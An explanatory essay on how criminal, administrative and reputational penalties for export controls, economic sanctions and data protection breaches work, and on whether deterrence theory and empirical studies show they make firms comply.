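# Criminal, Administrative and Reputational Penalties: What Makes Firms Comply with Technology Controls

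## What are criminal, administrative and reputational penalties?

A firm that breaks a rule on trade or technology can face criminal, administrative and reputational penalties. Criminal penalties, which may include prison, require a court to convict the firm or its employees. Administrative penalties, which American lawyers usually call "civil penalties", are fines or business restrictions that a government agency can impose without a conviction. A firm suffers a reputational penalty when investors, lenders or customers think less of it after learning what it did. Governments use prosecutions, agency fines and publicity to enforce export controls, economic sanctions and data protection law, though in very different proportions.

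### The three fields

Export controls are rules on who may receive which goods, software and technical know-how. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. The controls still apply after an item has left the country, so a machine that goes from South Korea to China, or changes hands inside China, may need a US licence. Their scope keeps growing. In November 2026 BIS extended them to some foreign data centres that give customers remote access to computing power, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

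Economic sanctions restrict whom people and firms may deal with or pay. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the American programmes, most of them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Some target countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Others target drug traffickers or people who spread weapons of mass destruction, wherever they are. A bank can break sanctions by passing on a payment, even if no goods move.

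Data protection law governs how organisations may use information about identifiable people. The leading example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforceable since May 2018. It presumes that using personal data is unlawful without a recognised legal basis, such as the person's consent. Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019), in *The European Union general data protection regulation*, point out that many of its requirements were already in a 1995 directive that few companies complied with, and they blame the very small fines. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the most it could then impose.

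### Who decides, and on what proof

Prosecutors bring criminal cases to court and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which usually includes proving intent. For export controls, the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section reserves criminal punishment for a person who acts "willfully", which American courts generally take to mean knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Only individuals can go to prison, and whether a company can be convicted at all depends on the country. An American court can convict a company for what an employee did on the job and for its benefit. German law has no corporate crime, so a German company faces only administrative fines, even when its managers face prison.

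In administrative cases, the agency that administers the rule also sets the penalty. The Commerce Secretary can fine a violator, revoke its licences or bar it from exporting, after notice and the chance of a hearing before the agency. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the Supreme Court held that such hearings require only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the violation must be more likely than not. Few cases reach a hearing. OFAC handles most cases by letter. It sends a pre-penalty notice, considers the answer, and then issues a penalty notice, settles, or makes a "finding of violation", a public rebuke without a fine. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Penalties and Findings of Violation*, OFAC can also refer a matter to the Justice Department.

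The same conduct can lead to both criminal and administrative penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to illegal exports and also settled with BIS. The two resolutions together cost it more than $140 million.

Both routes can take years. The German engineering firm Exyte took part in unlicensed transfers between March 2021 and March 2022, and BIS issued its order in January 2026, according to The Volkov Law Group's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte*. Teledyne FLIR, a maker of thermal cameras, settled in February 2026 over exports that went back to 2017, according to Wise, of the law firm Crowell & Moring. The government ordinarily has five years to bring such a case, though firms in settlement talks often agree to extend the deadline. Congress lengthened it to ten years for IEEPA cases in 2024. The House Foreign Affairs Committee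 voted 44 to 0 in April for a bill to do the same for export controls, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm is liable for a breach even if it neither knew of it nor intended it. American agencies can impose administrative penalties for export control and sanctions violations on this basis. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describe an exporter that sent 74 shipments to a Chinese company without the licence it needed. The exporter knew the company was off limits, but a customer had chosen it as a subcontractor, and a data entry error kept the exporter's screening software from checking it. BIS fined the exporter anyway, though prosecutors could hardly have proved a wilful crime on those facts.

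European data protection law is less strict than this. In the 2023 *Deutsche Wohnen* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a company under the GDPR only for an intentional or negligent infringement. Negligence is still a low bar, since a company that did not know it was breaking the law can be fined if it should have known.

### Settlements, self-disclosure and monitors

Most administrative cases end in a settlement, and the fine is only one of the terms. BIS can suspend all or part of the fine, and the firm then pays the suspended amount only if it breaks the agreement. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, through distributors, to two restricted Chinese firms. BIS imposed a suspended penalty of $1.7 million. In less serious cases, BIS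 has offered settlements with no fine in return for an admission, staff training and better controls.

Whether a settling firm must admit anything is disputed. Matthew Axelrod, then head of export enforcement at BIS, objected to settlements in which the firm neither admits nor denies the charge. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report two complaints: other companies learn nothing from a case without a statement of facts, and a large discount for a firm that admits nothing weakens deterrence.

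Voluntary self-disclosure is a firm's own report of its violation, made in the hope of a lighter penalty. Under OFAC's guidelines, the base penalty depends on whether the firm reported itself and whether the case is "egregious", and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg set out the resulting grid. For a single forbidden transaction of $1 million under IEEPA, at current rates, a firm that reports a non-egregious violation starts from $188,850, and one that waits for OFAC to find it starts from $377,700. If the case is egregious, the figures are $1 million and $2 million. In this example, reporting halves the base penalty, while a finding that the case is egregious raises it more than fivefold.

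The reward for self-disclosure is less predictable at BIS. Exyte reported itself and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum penalty was $5,700,060. Arnold & Porter (2026) think disclosure probably also helped it avoid an export ban, but note that BIS still chose to charge Exyte even though it had come forward and the goods were in the least restricted category.

The Justice Department went further for crimes in March 2026, when it adopted its first department-wide policy on companies that report themselves. DLA Piper's *DOJ National Security Division issues guidance on voluntary self-disclosures* (2026) explains that the policy covers every corporate criminal matter except antitrust, so it applies to export controls and sanctions. Previously, a company that reported a national security offence could expect a non-prosecution agreement, a contract in which prosecutors agree not to bring charges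 in exchange for promises. According to Steptoe, the presumption now is that prosecutors will decline the case altogether.

When prosecutors do proceed, the outcome may include a monitor, an outsider paid by the company who checks for a set term whether it is keeping its promises and reports back. A monitor may be a condition of court-approved probation after a guilty plea, or part of a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges and later drop them if the company meets its terms. The Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE got a court-appointed monitor after its 2017 guilty plea. BIS can similarly require a firm to pay for audits.

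### Denial orders and the Entity List

A denial order bars a person or firm from taking part in exports subject to US control. Others may not join in such a transaction with a denied person either, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. For a manufacturer that depends on American parts or software, a denial order can be worse than a fine.

BIS can impose a denial order as an administrative penalty. It can also issue a temporary order, without first hearing the other side, to stop a violation that is under way or about to happen. A temporary order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. After a criminal conviction, the Commerce Secretary may deny export privileges for up to ten years and may extend the ban to affiliated firms. BIS can also suspend an order, so that it takes effect only if the firm breaks its settlement. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, accepted a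 suspended order in February 2026, along with audits and a $252.5 million fine, according to a note on Mondaq.

The Entity List, which people often confuse with a denial order, is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom controlled items may not be sent without a licence. The department lists parties because of a risk to national security or foreign policy, and need not prove that they broke any law. The legal duty then falls on suppliers. The firms in the Exyte, Applied Materials and Californian cases got into trouble because their goods reached listed companies. The list's reach over companies that listed parties own is unsettled. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS published an "Affiliates Rule" that would have covered these companies, and then paused it.

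### The maximum penalties

American administrative maximums normally rise with inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. The government shutdown had left the country without the October 2025 consumer price figure that the formula requires, so Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts. The eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, still showed those amounts in *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* in August 2026. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) gives the same figure for IEEPA.

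| Law | Criminal maximum | Administrative maximum |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls (ECRA) | $1 million per violation; 20 years in prison for individuals | $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater; loss of licences; export ban |
| US sanctions (IEEPA) | $1 million per violation; 20 years in prison for individuals | $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
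| EU data protection (GDPR, Article 83) | None in the regulation; member states may add their own | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; €10 million or 2% for lesser breaches |
| German data protection (Federal Data Protection Act, section 42) | Three years in prison or a fine, for knowingly passing on many people's non-public data without authority and for commercial gain | GDPR fines apply |

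The criminal fines in the American rows look small next to the administrative ones, but they somewhat understate what a convicted exporter can lose. A general sentencing statute lets federal courts impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence, and the exporter also forfeits the goods and the proceeds.

The maximum American administrative fine depends on the number and value of the illegal transactions, while the GDPR maximum depends on the group's turnover. Applied Materials paid the full American maximum of twice the value of its shipments, which implies shipments of about $126 million. For small sales, a fixed maximum per violation applies instead. The Californian company's 18 violations exposed it to a fine of some $6.7 million, nearly 17 times what the brushes sold for. Under the GDPR, a group with a turnover of €50 billion faces a fine of up to €2 billion, however much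 it earned from the data.

David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that ECRA's maximum fines are too low to punish and deter. Peters (2026) compared them with the fines for arms exports, where the fixed amount is about $1.2 million per violation. A bill before Congress, U.S. Congress' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025), would raise ECRA's fixed amount to that level and the multiple from two times the transaction's value to four.

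### Reputational loss

Reputational loss is the fall in a firm's market value after its misconduct is revealed, beyond the expected fines and legal costs. Suppose a company loses $500 million in market value on the day the news breaks, after adjusting for how the whole market moved, and investors expect $200 million in fines and legal costs. The other $300 million is the reputational loss, which reflects business that investors think the company will lose or have to do on worse terms.

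No official imposes a reputational penalty, and it has no standard of proof or maximum. Governments can influence it only indirectly, through what they publish and when. It is easiest to measure for companies with publicly traded shares, which leaves out the small trading firms that appear in many smuggling cases.

### What would count as a change in behaviour

Lawmakers want fewer violations, but this is the hardest result to observe because agencies can count only the violations they find. Researchers therefore often study a related outcome.

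Spending on compliance is one such measure. Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a larger export control programme in November 2026, in the week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress. This change in behaviour may owe more to political attention than to any penalty, and a bigger programme does not guarantee fewer illegal sales.

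Self-reporting figures are similarly hard to interpret. Reports of data breaches to the British regulator quadrupled in the months when the GDPR became enforceable. But the GDPR also widened the definition of a breach, as Hoofnagle and colleagues note, so we cannot tell from the rise how much more candid companies became.

Penalties can also lead firms to give up legal business. A bank may close the accounts of honest customers in a risky country because checking them costs more than the bank earns from them. This is more likely when the rules are hard to follow, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, warns of a growing compliance burden as the Commerce Department focuses on enforcement and talks less with industry. Whether giving up this business counts as success depends on the purpose of the rule.

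The firm may instead move the forbidden activity to a country that does not punish it. This is called leakage, and it makes penalties hard to judge by national figures, because a firm that has moved its violations abroad looks the same in the original country's statistics as a firm that has stopped.

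## When does a penalty make compliance the cheaper choice?

In the simplest theory of deterrence, a firm compares what it would earn by breaking a rule with what it would lose if an agency caught it, and complies when the likely loss is larger. The economist Gary Becker built a formal model on this idea in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the original article) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In this account, offenders differ from everyone else in what they stand to gain or lose, not in their psychology.

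For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the model comes down to one inequality. Let G be the gain from the violation, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty. The firm complies if

p × F > G

The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. If a violation brings in $1 million and the chance of punishment is one in ten, the penalty has to exceed $10 million for compliance to be the cheaper choice.

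In theory, the probability of a fine (p) and its size (F) are interchangeable. A 10% chance of a $10 million fine costs the firm $1 million on average, and so does a 1% chance of a $100 million fine. The rare, large fine is cheaper for the government, because investigators and courts cost money, while a fine only moves money from the firm to the treasury. Becker concluded that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a government would do best to catch very few of them and punish those few very heavily.

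### Why rare, heavy fines disappoint

People who have worked in the courts tend to think that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's model, this is true only of offenders who prefer risk. Early studies of seven American felonies found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Becker took this as a sign that criminals prefer risk, but for companies there are more ordinary explanations.

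A firm cannot lose more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. By the same logic, a trading company worth $200,000 loses no more from a $20 million fine than from a $2 million one. The larger fine would not deter it any more than the smaller one, but doubling its chance of punishment would double its expected penalty.

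Delay also weakens a fine. A firm that will pay in five years can invest the money in the meantime, and the manager who approved the sale may have left by then.

Deterrence also depends on the manager's own estimate of the chance of punishment. If the true chance is 15% and an optimistic manager puts it at 5%, the fine must be three times as large to have the same effect. If a manager never thinks about getting caught, no fine is large enough. This may be common. Arlen and Kornhauser (2023), in *Battle for Our Souls*, draw on psychological research to argue that people usually make such choices quickly and intuitively, without weighing costs and benefits. They also find that people tend to follow their self-interest unless the legal rule is prominent when they choose. Regular enforcement probably keeps a rule in mind better than one high-profile case every ten years.

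Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so raising the penalty F can lower the probability of punishment p.

### The American export fine, worked through

Legislatures also cap fines, so an agency cannot always make up for a low chance of detection by raising the fine. Suppose an exporter makes an illegal sale worth V at a profit margin of m, for a gain of mV. For any sale above about $187,000, the maximum American administrative fine is twice the value of the transaction, or 2V. If p is the chance of punishment, that fine deters the sale if p × 2V > mV, or p > m/2. At a margin of 40%, the chance of punishment has to exceed 20%.

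That calculation treats the fine as paid at once, but in practice exporters pay years later, as Exyte and Teledyne FLIR did. If the exporter discounts future money at 10% a year, a fine of 2V due in five years costs it only about 1.24V today, so the chance of punishment has to exceed 32% for compliance to be the cheaper choice. The bill before Congress would introduce a cap of 4V, which would lower that threshold to 16%.

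| Profit margin | Fine of 2V, paid at once | Fine of 2V, paid after five years | Fine of 4V, paid after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% | 16% | 8% |
| 40% | 20% | 32% | 16% |
| 60% | 30% | 48% | 24% |

Each figure is the chance of punishment above which the fine deters, assuming the exporter keeps its profit. If it also had to hand over that profit when it paid the fine, the threshold at a 40% margin would fall from 20% to about 17% for immediate payment, and from 32% to 27% for payment after five years.

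The table also assumes that BIS imposes the maximum penalty, which it often does not. Exyte, which reported itself, paid about 26% of its maximum. If a firm expected to pay that share, deterring a sale at a 40% margin would take a 76% chance of punishment, even with immediate payment. With a five-year delay, the firm would still profit even if punishment were certain. On these numbers, settlement size matters at least as much as the maximum.

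The reverse is true for small sales, because the fixed maximum per violation applies. The Californian brush maker, for example, faced a maximum fine of nearly 17 times the value of its sale. At a 40% margin, the threat of a fine that size deters a firm if the chance of punishment is above about 2.4%, assuming the firm has the money and pays at once.

### Checks before the harm

A firm's assets limit the penalty it can pay, and this limit matters most when the possible harm is enormous. Shavell imagines an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant where an accident could cost billions. Since the utility can lose only its $100 million, it may build a plant that it should not, and spend too little on safety. Insurance does not easily solve the problem. If a person with $30,000 in assets bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70 percent of the premium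 would pay for losses that the person would not have to bear without insurance.

In Shavell's analysis, the legal standard also affects how much care a firm with few assets takes. Under strict liability, care only lowers the chance of having to pay, so the firm takes too little. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care escapes liability completely. This stronger incentive works even on some firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they could cause. In this respect the GDPR's negligence standard has an advantage over American strict liability, although it depends on regulators and courts knowing what proper care is.

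The alternative is to regulate the activity before anything goes wrong. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than officials do, and it usually costs less to run because the state has to act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when wrongdoers could not pay for the harm or would probably never face a claim for it. Serious dangers to health and the environment tend to favour regulation on these grounds.

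Many exports may do harm that far exceeds the exporter's assets and that victims can rarely trace back, as when a foreign army builds a smuggled component into a missile. Export licensing is the kind of regulation Shavell has in mind, since an official examines the buyer and the intended use before the goods leave. An exporter who skips this step is liable whether or not any harm follows, so the government can act while the exporter still has money, without having to prove what the goods did.

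Licensing does not remove the need for penalties, since a firm that expects to get away with an illegal sale will not apply for a licence. Officials may also refuse harmless exports or approve dangerous ones, because they know less about the goods than the seller does. Shavell (1983) modelled the shortcomings of both methods in a second paper from the same year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, and found that governments should generally use them together.

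### The employee's calculation

Employees decide whether to make an illegal sale and shareholders pay the fine, so the firm is not the single decision-maker assumed so far. Suppose a salesperson earns a 5% commission on an illegal sale of $1 million, and the chance of punishment is 25%. The firm makes $400,000 and faces an expected fine of $500,000. The salesperson makes $50,000. If the worst consequence is dismissal, and finding another job would cost the salesperson $100,000, the expected loss is only $25,000. The salesperson therefore gains by making the sale, even though the firm would rather not make it.

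The firm can narrow this gap by paying bonuses differently or by dismissing people who break the rules, but it cannot take more from employees than they have. The state faces the same limit when it fines individuals, and an employer may find ways to compensate them. A prison sentence does not depend on the offender's assets, and an employer cannot serve it for them. Becker measured the loss to the offender as forgone earnings plus the value of lost freedom, so the same term is a heavier penalty for a well-paid executive than for a clerk. Prison is also expensive for the rest of society, which is a reason to reserve it for cases where fines are not enough.

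Arlen and Kornhauser conclude that the law has to punish both the individual and the firm. Individuals need to face a substantial probability of conviction because they are the ones tempted to break the law. The firm needs to lose money on the violation because it controls the conditions in which they decide whether to comply, including their sales targets, their training and how often they are reminded of the law. A firm that profits from violations has little reason to change those conditions.

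However, prosecutors often need evidence from a company to convict its employees, as Arlen explained in Corporate Crime Reporter's interview, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*. Whether the company will provide it depends on how the law treats the company.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) showed that strict corporate liability can discourage firms from policing their staff. An internal audit deters some employees from committing violations, which saves the firm money. But it also uncovers violations that the government might never have found, and the firm is liable for them all.

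Suppose employees commit ten violations a year, the government discovers one in ten, and each discovery costs the firm $1 million. The expected cost is $1 million a year. Auditing cuts the violations to six, but the audit reports and the staff who know about them raise the chance of discovery to 30%. The expected cost is now $1.8 million plus the price of the audits, so the firm is worse off even though it prevented four violations. Raising the fine does not help, because it increases the expected penalties with and without auditing in the same proportion.

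Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, distinguish preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as better pay for managers who obey the law, make violations less attractive without affecting the chance that the government finds them. Strict liability gives firms enough incentive to take these measures. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance of discovery, and firms need a separate reward for taking them.

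Credit for voluntary self-disclosure is such a reward, but a firm that has just found a violation saves money by reporting it only if the reduced penalty is smaller than the full penalty multiplied by the chance that the government would have found out anyway. Since OFAC only halves the base penalty, reporting would save money, if nothing else changed, only for a firm that thought discovery more likely than not. If OFAC would treat silence as making the case egregious, the base penalty for a $1 million transaction would be $188,850 with disclosure and $2 million without it, and reporting would save money if the chance of discovery exceeded about 9%.

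Arlen and Kraakman argue against full forgiveness, although it would attract the most reports. A firm that escapes liability by behaving responsibly doesn't pay for all the harm its business does to others, so it will do too much of the activity that produces the violations. They propose a high penalty for firms that neglect their policing duties and a lower one for firms that fulfil them. Even the lower penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $1 million of harm and has a one in five chance of discovery, a firm that fulfilled its duties would pay $5 million, and a negligent firm would pay more.

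The Justice Department is much more generous than this to firms that report themselves. It presumes that it will decline to prosecute them, although BIS and OFAC can still fine them. In *Crime and the Corporation*, Coffee (2022) calls even the earlier American system "more carrots than sticks", and objects particularly to sentencing credits for compliance programmes that had failed. The two criticisms are compatible, because a firm that hands over evidence gives prosecutors something they could not easily get otherwise, while a firm with a compliance manual may have given them nothing.

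### Persuasion first

The main rival to pure deterrence matches the regulator's response to the firm's attitude. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm does not cooperate. They pictured the possible responses as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the broad base of advice and persuasion. Above that come warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and finally licence withdrawal. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

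They argue that firms break rules for different reasons. Some weigh the gains against the expected penalty, as Becker's offenders do, but others misunderstand the rule or are badly organised, and many want to obey the law. Punishing a well-meaning firm wastes money and may lead it to hide things from the regulator. Persuasion costs little, and it also works on calculating firms if they believe the regulator can and will escalate to the most severe penalties.

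The threat of a denial order can easily satisfy Becker's inequality for a firm that expects to stay in the business for years. An exporter that earns $20 million a year from controlled goods would be foolish to risk a denial order for a $400,000 gain, even if its first violation brought only a warning. BIS already has most of the steps in an escalating series of penalties, from settlements without a fine to suspended denial orders like the one Applied Materials accepted.

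Escalation is much weaker against a firm that does not expect to exist by the second step. A smuggler can set up a company for a few shipments and close it when the warning letter arrives. Escalation also requires the regulator to notice the first violation, which can itself do the damage. It works best on careless but established companies, while deterring a disposable company means catching it early or pursuing its owners personally.

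### Errors and excessive caution

Agencies sometimes punish firms that did nothing wrong. Apart from the injustice, this weakens deterrence. Let q be the probability that a firm that complies will nevertheless have to pay. Breaking the rule then costs the firm only the extra risk, so it complies if

(p − q) × F > G

In the export example with immediate payment, if 5% of compliant exporters were fined, the chance of punishing a guilty one would have to exceed 25% instead of 20%. Strict liability has a similar effect on firms that try to comply. Screening software did not prevent a fine for the exporter with the data entry error, and other firms may conclude that precautions are worth less than they thought. Requiring stronger proof lowers q, but it also lowers p because some guilty firms will go free.

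Expected penalties also explain why banks turn away honest customers. Suppose a bank earns $2,000 a year from a customer in a risky country. If there is a 1% chance each year that the bank misses a forbidden payment and OFAC imposes a $377,700 penalty, the expected penalty is $3,777 a year, so the bank will close the account.

How many violations a government should accept depends on the harm they cause. Becker's goal was to minimise the total cost of offences, not to eliminate them. That total includes the cost of enforcement and counts the offender's gain as a benefit. This approach makes sense for late breach notifications, and it supports penalties based on harm, like Arlen and Kraakman's. It makes less sense for sales of centrifuge parts to a nuclear weapons programme, where a government wants no sales at all. There the penalty has to exceed the seller's gain divided by the chance of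 punishment, and losing some legitimate trade may be acceptable.

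## Do criminal penalties deter companies better than administrative ones?

Nobody has shown that criminal penalties deter companies better than administrative ones. A fair test would compare similar violations of one rule, some of which went to prosecutors and others to an agency, and no published study appears to have done this. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson wrote in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (2020) that researchers know relatively little about whether prosecution works better than civil lawsuits or regulatory action.

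It is hard to test whether criminal penalties deter companies better than administrative ones because prosecutors choose their cases. They tend to take the most serious violations and those with the best evidence of intent, and they often act alongside an agency, as in the Cadence case. If convicted firms went on to break more rules than fined firms, that might only mean that prosecutors had picked worse firms.

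The answer is not clear in theory either. A company cannot go to prison, so a conviction mostly costs it money, as an administrative fine does, and criminal cases are harder to win. If an agency could win eight of every ten cases and prosecutors only three, a conviction would have to cost the firm about 2.7 times as much as an administrative penalty to deter it equally. A conviction might cost that much if the firm also lost customers or government contracts. The biggest difference between criminal and administrative law is that criminal law can send managers to prison.

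### The Campbell review

The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of social policy research. The team searched 41 databases and other sources for published and unpublished studies, in English and from before 2012, that evaluated a legal or administrative measure and reported at least one kind of corporate misconduct. Each study also needed a comparison, such as firms that the measure did not affect, or the same firms before it took effect. The team found 265 eligible studies, though many did not report enough data to calculate an effect.

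The category "regulatory policy" covered measures that make violations more likely to be discovered, such as inspections or a larger agency budget. "Punitive sanctions" covered prosecutions, guilty verdicts, jail sentences and fines. Because that category includes both criminal and administrative punishments, the results can indicate whether punishment works, but not which kind works better.

The table shows average correlations from studies that compared firms or people at one point in time. A positive figure means that more of the measure was associated with less offending, and brackets show the 95% confidence interval.

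| Measure | Offending by firms | Offending by individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.083 (−0.02 to 0.18), 10 studies | 0.029 (−0.08 to 0.14), 11 studies |
| Regulatory policy | −0.061 (−0.18 to 0.06), 18 studies | 0.095 (0.00 to 0.19), 2 studies |
| Several measures combined | 0.114 (0.01 to 0.22), 6 studies | 0.096 (0.00 to 0.19), 5 studies |

Only the combined measures had a statistically significant effect on both firms and individuals, and the effect was small, with a correlation of 0.114, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in offending. New laws had a barely detectable effect on firms, and there were too few studies to estimate their effect on individuals.

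The result for regulatory policy depended on how researchers measured it. The 18 studies in the table correlated the amount of regulation with the amount of offending and found no significant relationship. Another eight compared two groups of firms and found that regulatory policy had a large and significant effect. Overall, Simpson and colleagues calculated 25 averages, of which 16 pointed towards deterrence and four were significant, and they called their findings inconclusive.

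The US Justice Department's website CrimeSolutions, which rates crime prevention practices, was less cautious. It used the review to label corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective", partly because punitive sanctions had no significant effect on firms across the ten studies in the table. But the confidence interval for those studies runs up to 0.18, so punishment may have no effect or a larger one than the combined measures appear to have. CrimeSolutions also left out the combined measures and the eight group comparisons in which regulatory policy did well.

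Two years later, largely the same team published a follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Among single measures, only regulatory policy significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combined measures did so consistently, for both companies and individuals. The team concluded that regular inspections together with education or cooperation may have a substantial effect, and that a mixture of measures would probably have the largest effect.

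Later reviews have done little to check these results. A 2021 handbook chapter, also called *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, relies heavily on the meta-analysis. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson planned to finish an updated review by August 2021, but an evidence map kept by the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation still lists it as ongoing. The map records high confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues and low confidence in the follow-up by Schell-Busey and colleagues, which has the clearer conclusions.

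### Why the estimates are weak

Official records miss undetected violations, so better enforcement can increase recorded violations while reducing actual ones. Suppose firms commit 1,000 violations a year and inspectors find 10% of them, or 100. The agency then doubles its inspections and finds 20%, and firms respond by cutting violations to 700. A researcher using the records would see violations rise by 40%, from 100 to 140, even though actual violations fell by 30%.

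Regulators also concentrate on the worst firms. In *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?*, Simpson, Garner and Gibbs (2007) found that American companies with the worst environmental records received the most inspections and sanctions, but that these had little effect on whether the companies offended again. They found little evidence that either punishment or cooperation deterred companies. When agencies choose their targets this way, punishment is correlated with more offending even if each penalty reduces offending somewhat.

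Both problems make penalties look less effective than they are, while poor study design makes them look more effective. In the Campbell review, studies of punishment that did not control for other influences on firms found more deterrence than studies that did, and older studies generally found more than newer ones. We can't tell which error is larger, so the true effect could be above or below the averages.

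Results also depend on whether a study uses official records or surveys. Simpson and colleagues mostly found stronger deterrence in studies that asked people about their own behaviour and expectations. Rorie (2022), in *Using Meta-Analysis/Systematic Review to Examine Corporate Compliance*, looked at reviews across several fields and found that in some of them self-reports and official data gave different answers.

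The averages also group price-fixing, pollution, unsafe workplaces and late paperwork together as "corporate crime". Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018), in *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, criticised their own earlier work on this ground, since a meta-analysis assumes that its studies measure the same thing. For example, when Simpson and colleagues separated the offences behind the figure of −0.061 for regulatory policy and firms, more regulation was associated with less financial crime but more environmental crime, so the average describes neither. Nearly half of all their effect sizes concerned the environment, 30% concerned financial offences, and most came from American studies, which is a reason for caution about applying them to export controls or data protection.

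### Does a mix of measures work better?

John Braithwaite, who co-wrote *Responsive Regulation*, replied to the 2016 paper in the same journal issue with *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016). He considered its conclusions credible given the limits of the data. He stressed inspections, which deter by making detection more likely, and thought that mixing deterrents with remedies works. He left the kind of mixture, and how to combine punishment with persuasion, to further research.

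He disagreed with the call for a more consistent measure of corporate crime. Governments enforce workplace safety law because they want fewer deaths and injuries, so he thought researchers should also count studies that measure these outcomes directly. Such studies can avoid part of the detection problem, because an agency learns of most workplace deaths whether or not it inspected the site. For export controls, the equivalent would be to measure how many restricted goods reach forbidden buyers.

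The finding on mixtures supports Braithwaite's own theory only weakly. The Campbell review's combined category held studies that had merged several measures into one index, for example by adding managers' estimates of the chance of prosecution to their estimates of the chance of inspection. These studies did not compare agencies that used many tools with agencies that used one. An index may predict behaviour better than a single question simply because it measures a manager's overall fear of the law more accurately. The averages for firms, 0.114 for combined measures and 0.083 for punishment alone, are also too close to show that either is better.

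Evidence from outside the meta-analyses also supports inspections. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by the economist Mark Cohen, who found that US Coast Guard inspections reduced oil spills and that the frequency of inspections mattered more than the severity of sanctions. It also cites a review by Gray and Shimshack, who found that monitoring and enforcement deterred both the polluters that regulators had acted against and other firms.

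### What managers say they would do

Simpson and colleagues also surveyed managers to find out what would stop them from breaking environmental law. They recruited 70 from two manufacturers, one in steel and one in pulp and paper, and 91 from a commercial mailing list of people who make environmental decisions. Each read one or two short stories. In one, a manager ignores an order from the Environmental Protection Agency, and in the other, a manager releases a toxic substance into a local waterway at well above the permitted level. Respondents rated how likely they would be to do the same.

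In 70.5% of the responses, managers said there was no chance they would offend. To explain the rest, the researchers asked how likely and how serious arrest or a personal lawsuit would be, and combined the answers into a scale of legal risk. A second scale covered informal costs, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates. With the other factors in the model held constant, a one-unit rise in legal risk cut the odds of being willing to offend by 43%, and a one-unit rise in informal costs cut them by 51%. For a manager with a 30% chance of being willing, that chance would fall to about 20% with the rise in legal risk, or 17% with the rise in informal costs.

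The researchers also asked about penalties for the company. The answers correlated so strongly with those about personal penalties that neither type of penalty had a significant effect when the model included both. In separate models, personal penalties had the stronger and more consistent effect. This is some of the best evidence that managers fear their own punishment more than their employer's.

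This evidence is still only suggestive. The researchers randomly varied the details of each story, including whether the firm ran audits, had an anonymous hotline, or had fired or reprimanded people for similar conduct. None of these details had a significant effect. The two scales that did matter measured the respondents' own opinions, which the researchers had not varied. Managers who would never pollute a river may also tend to think an arrest would be a catastrophe, in which case the fear isn't what prevents the offence.

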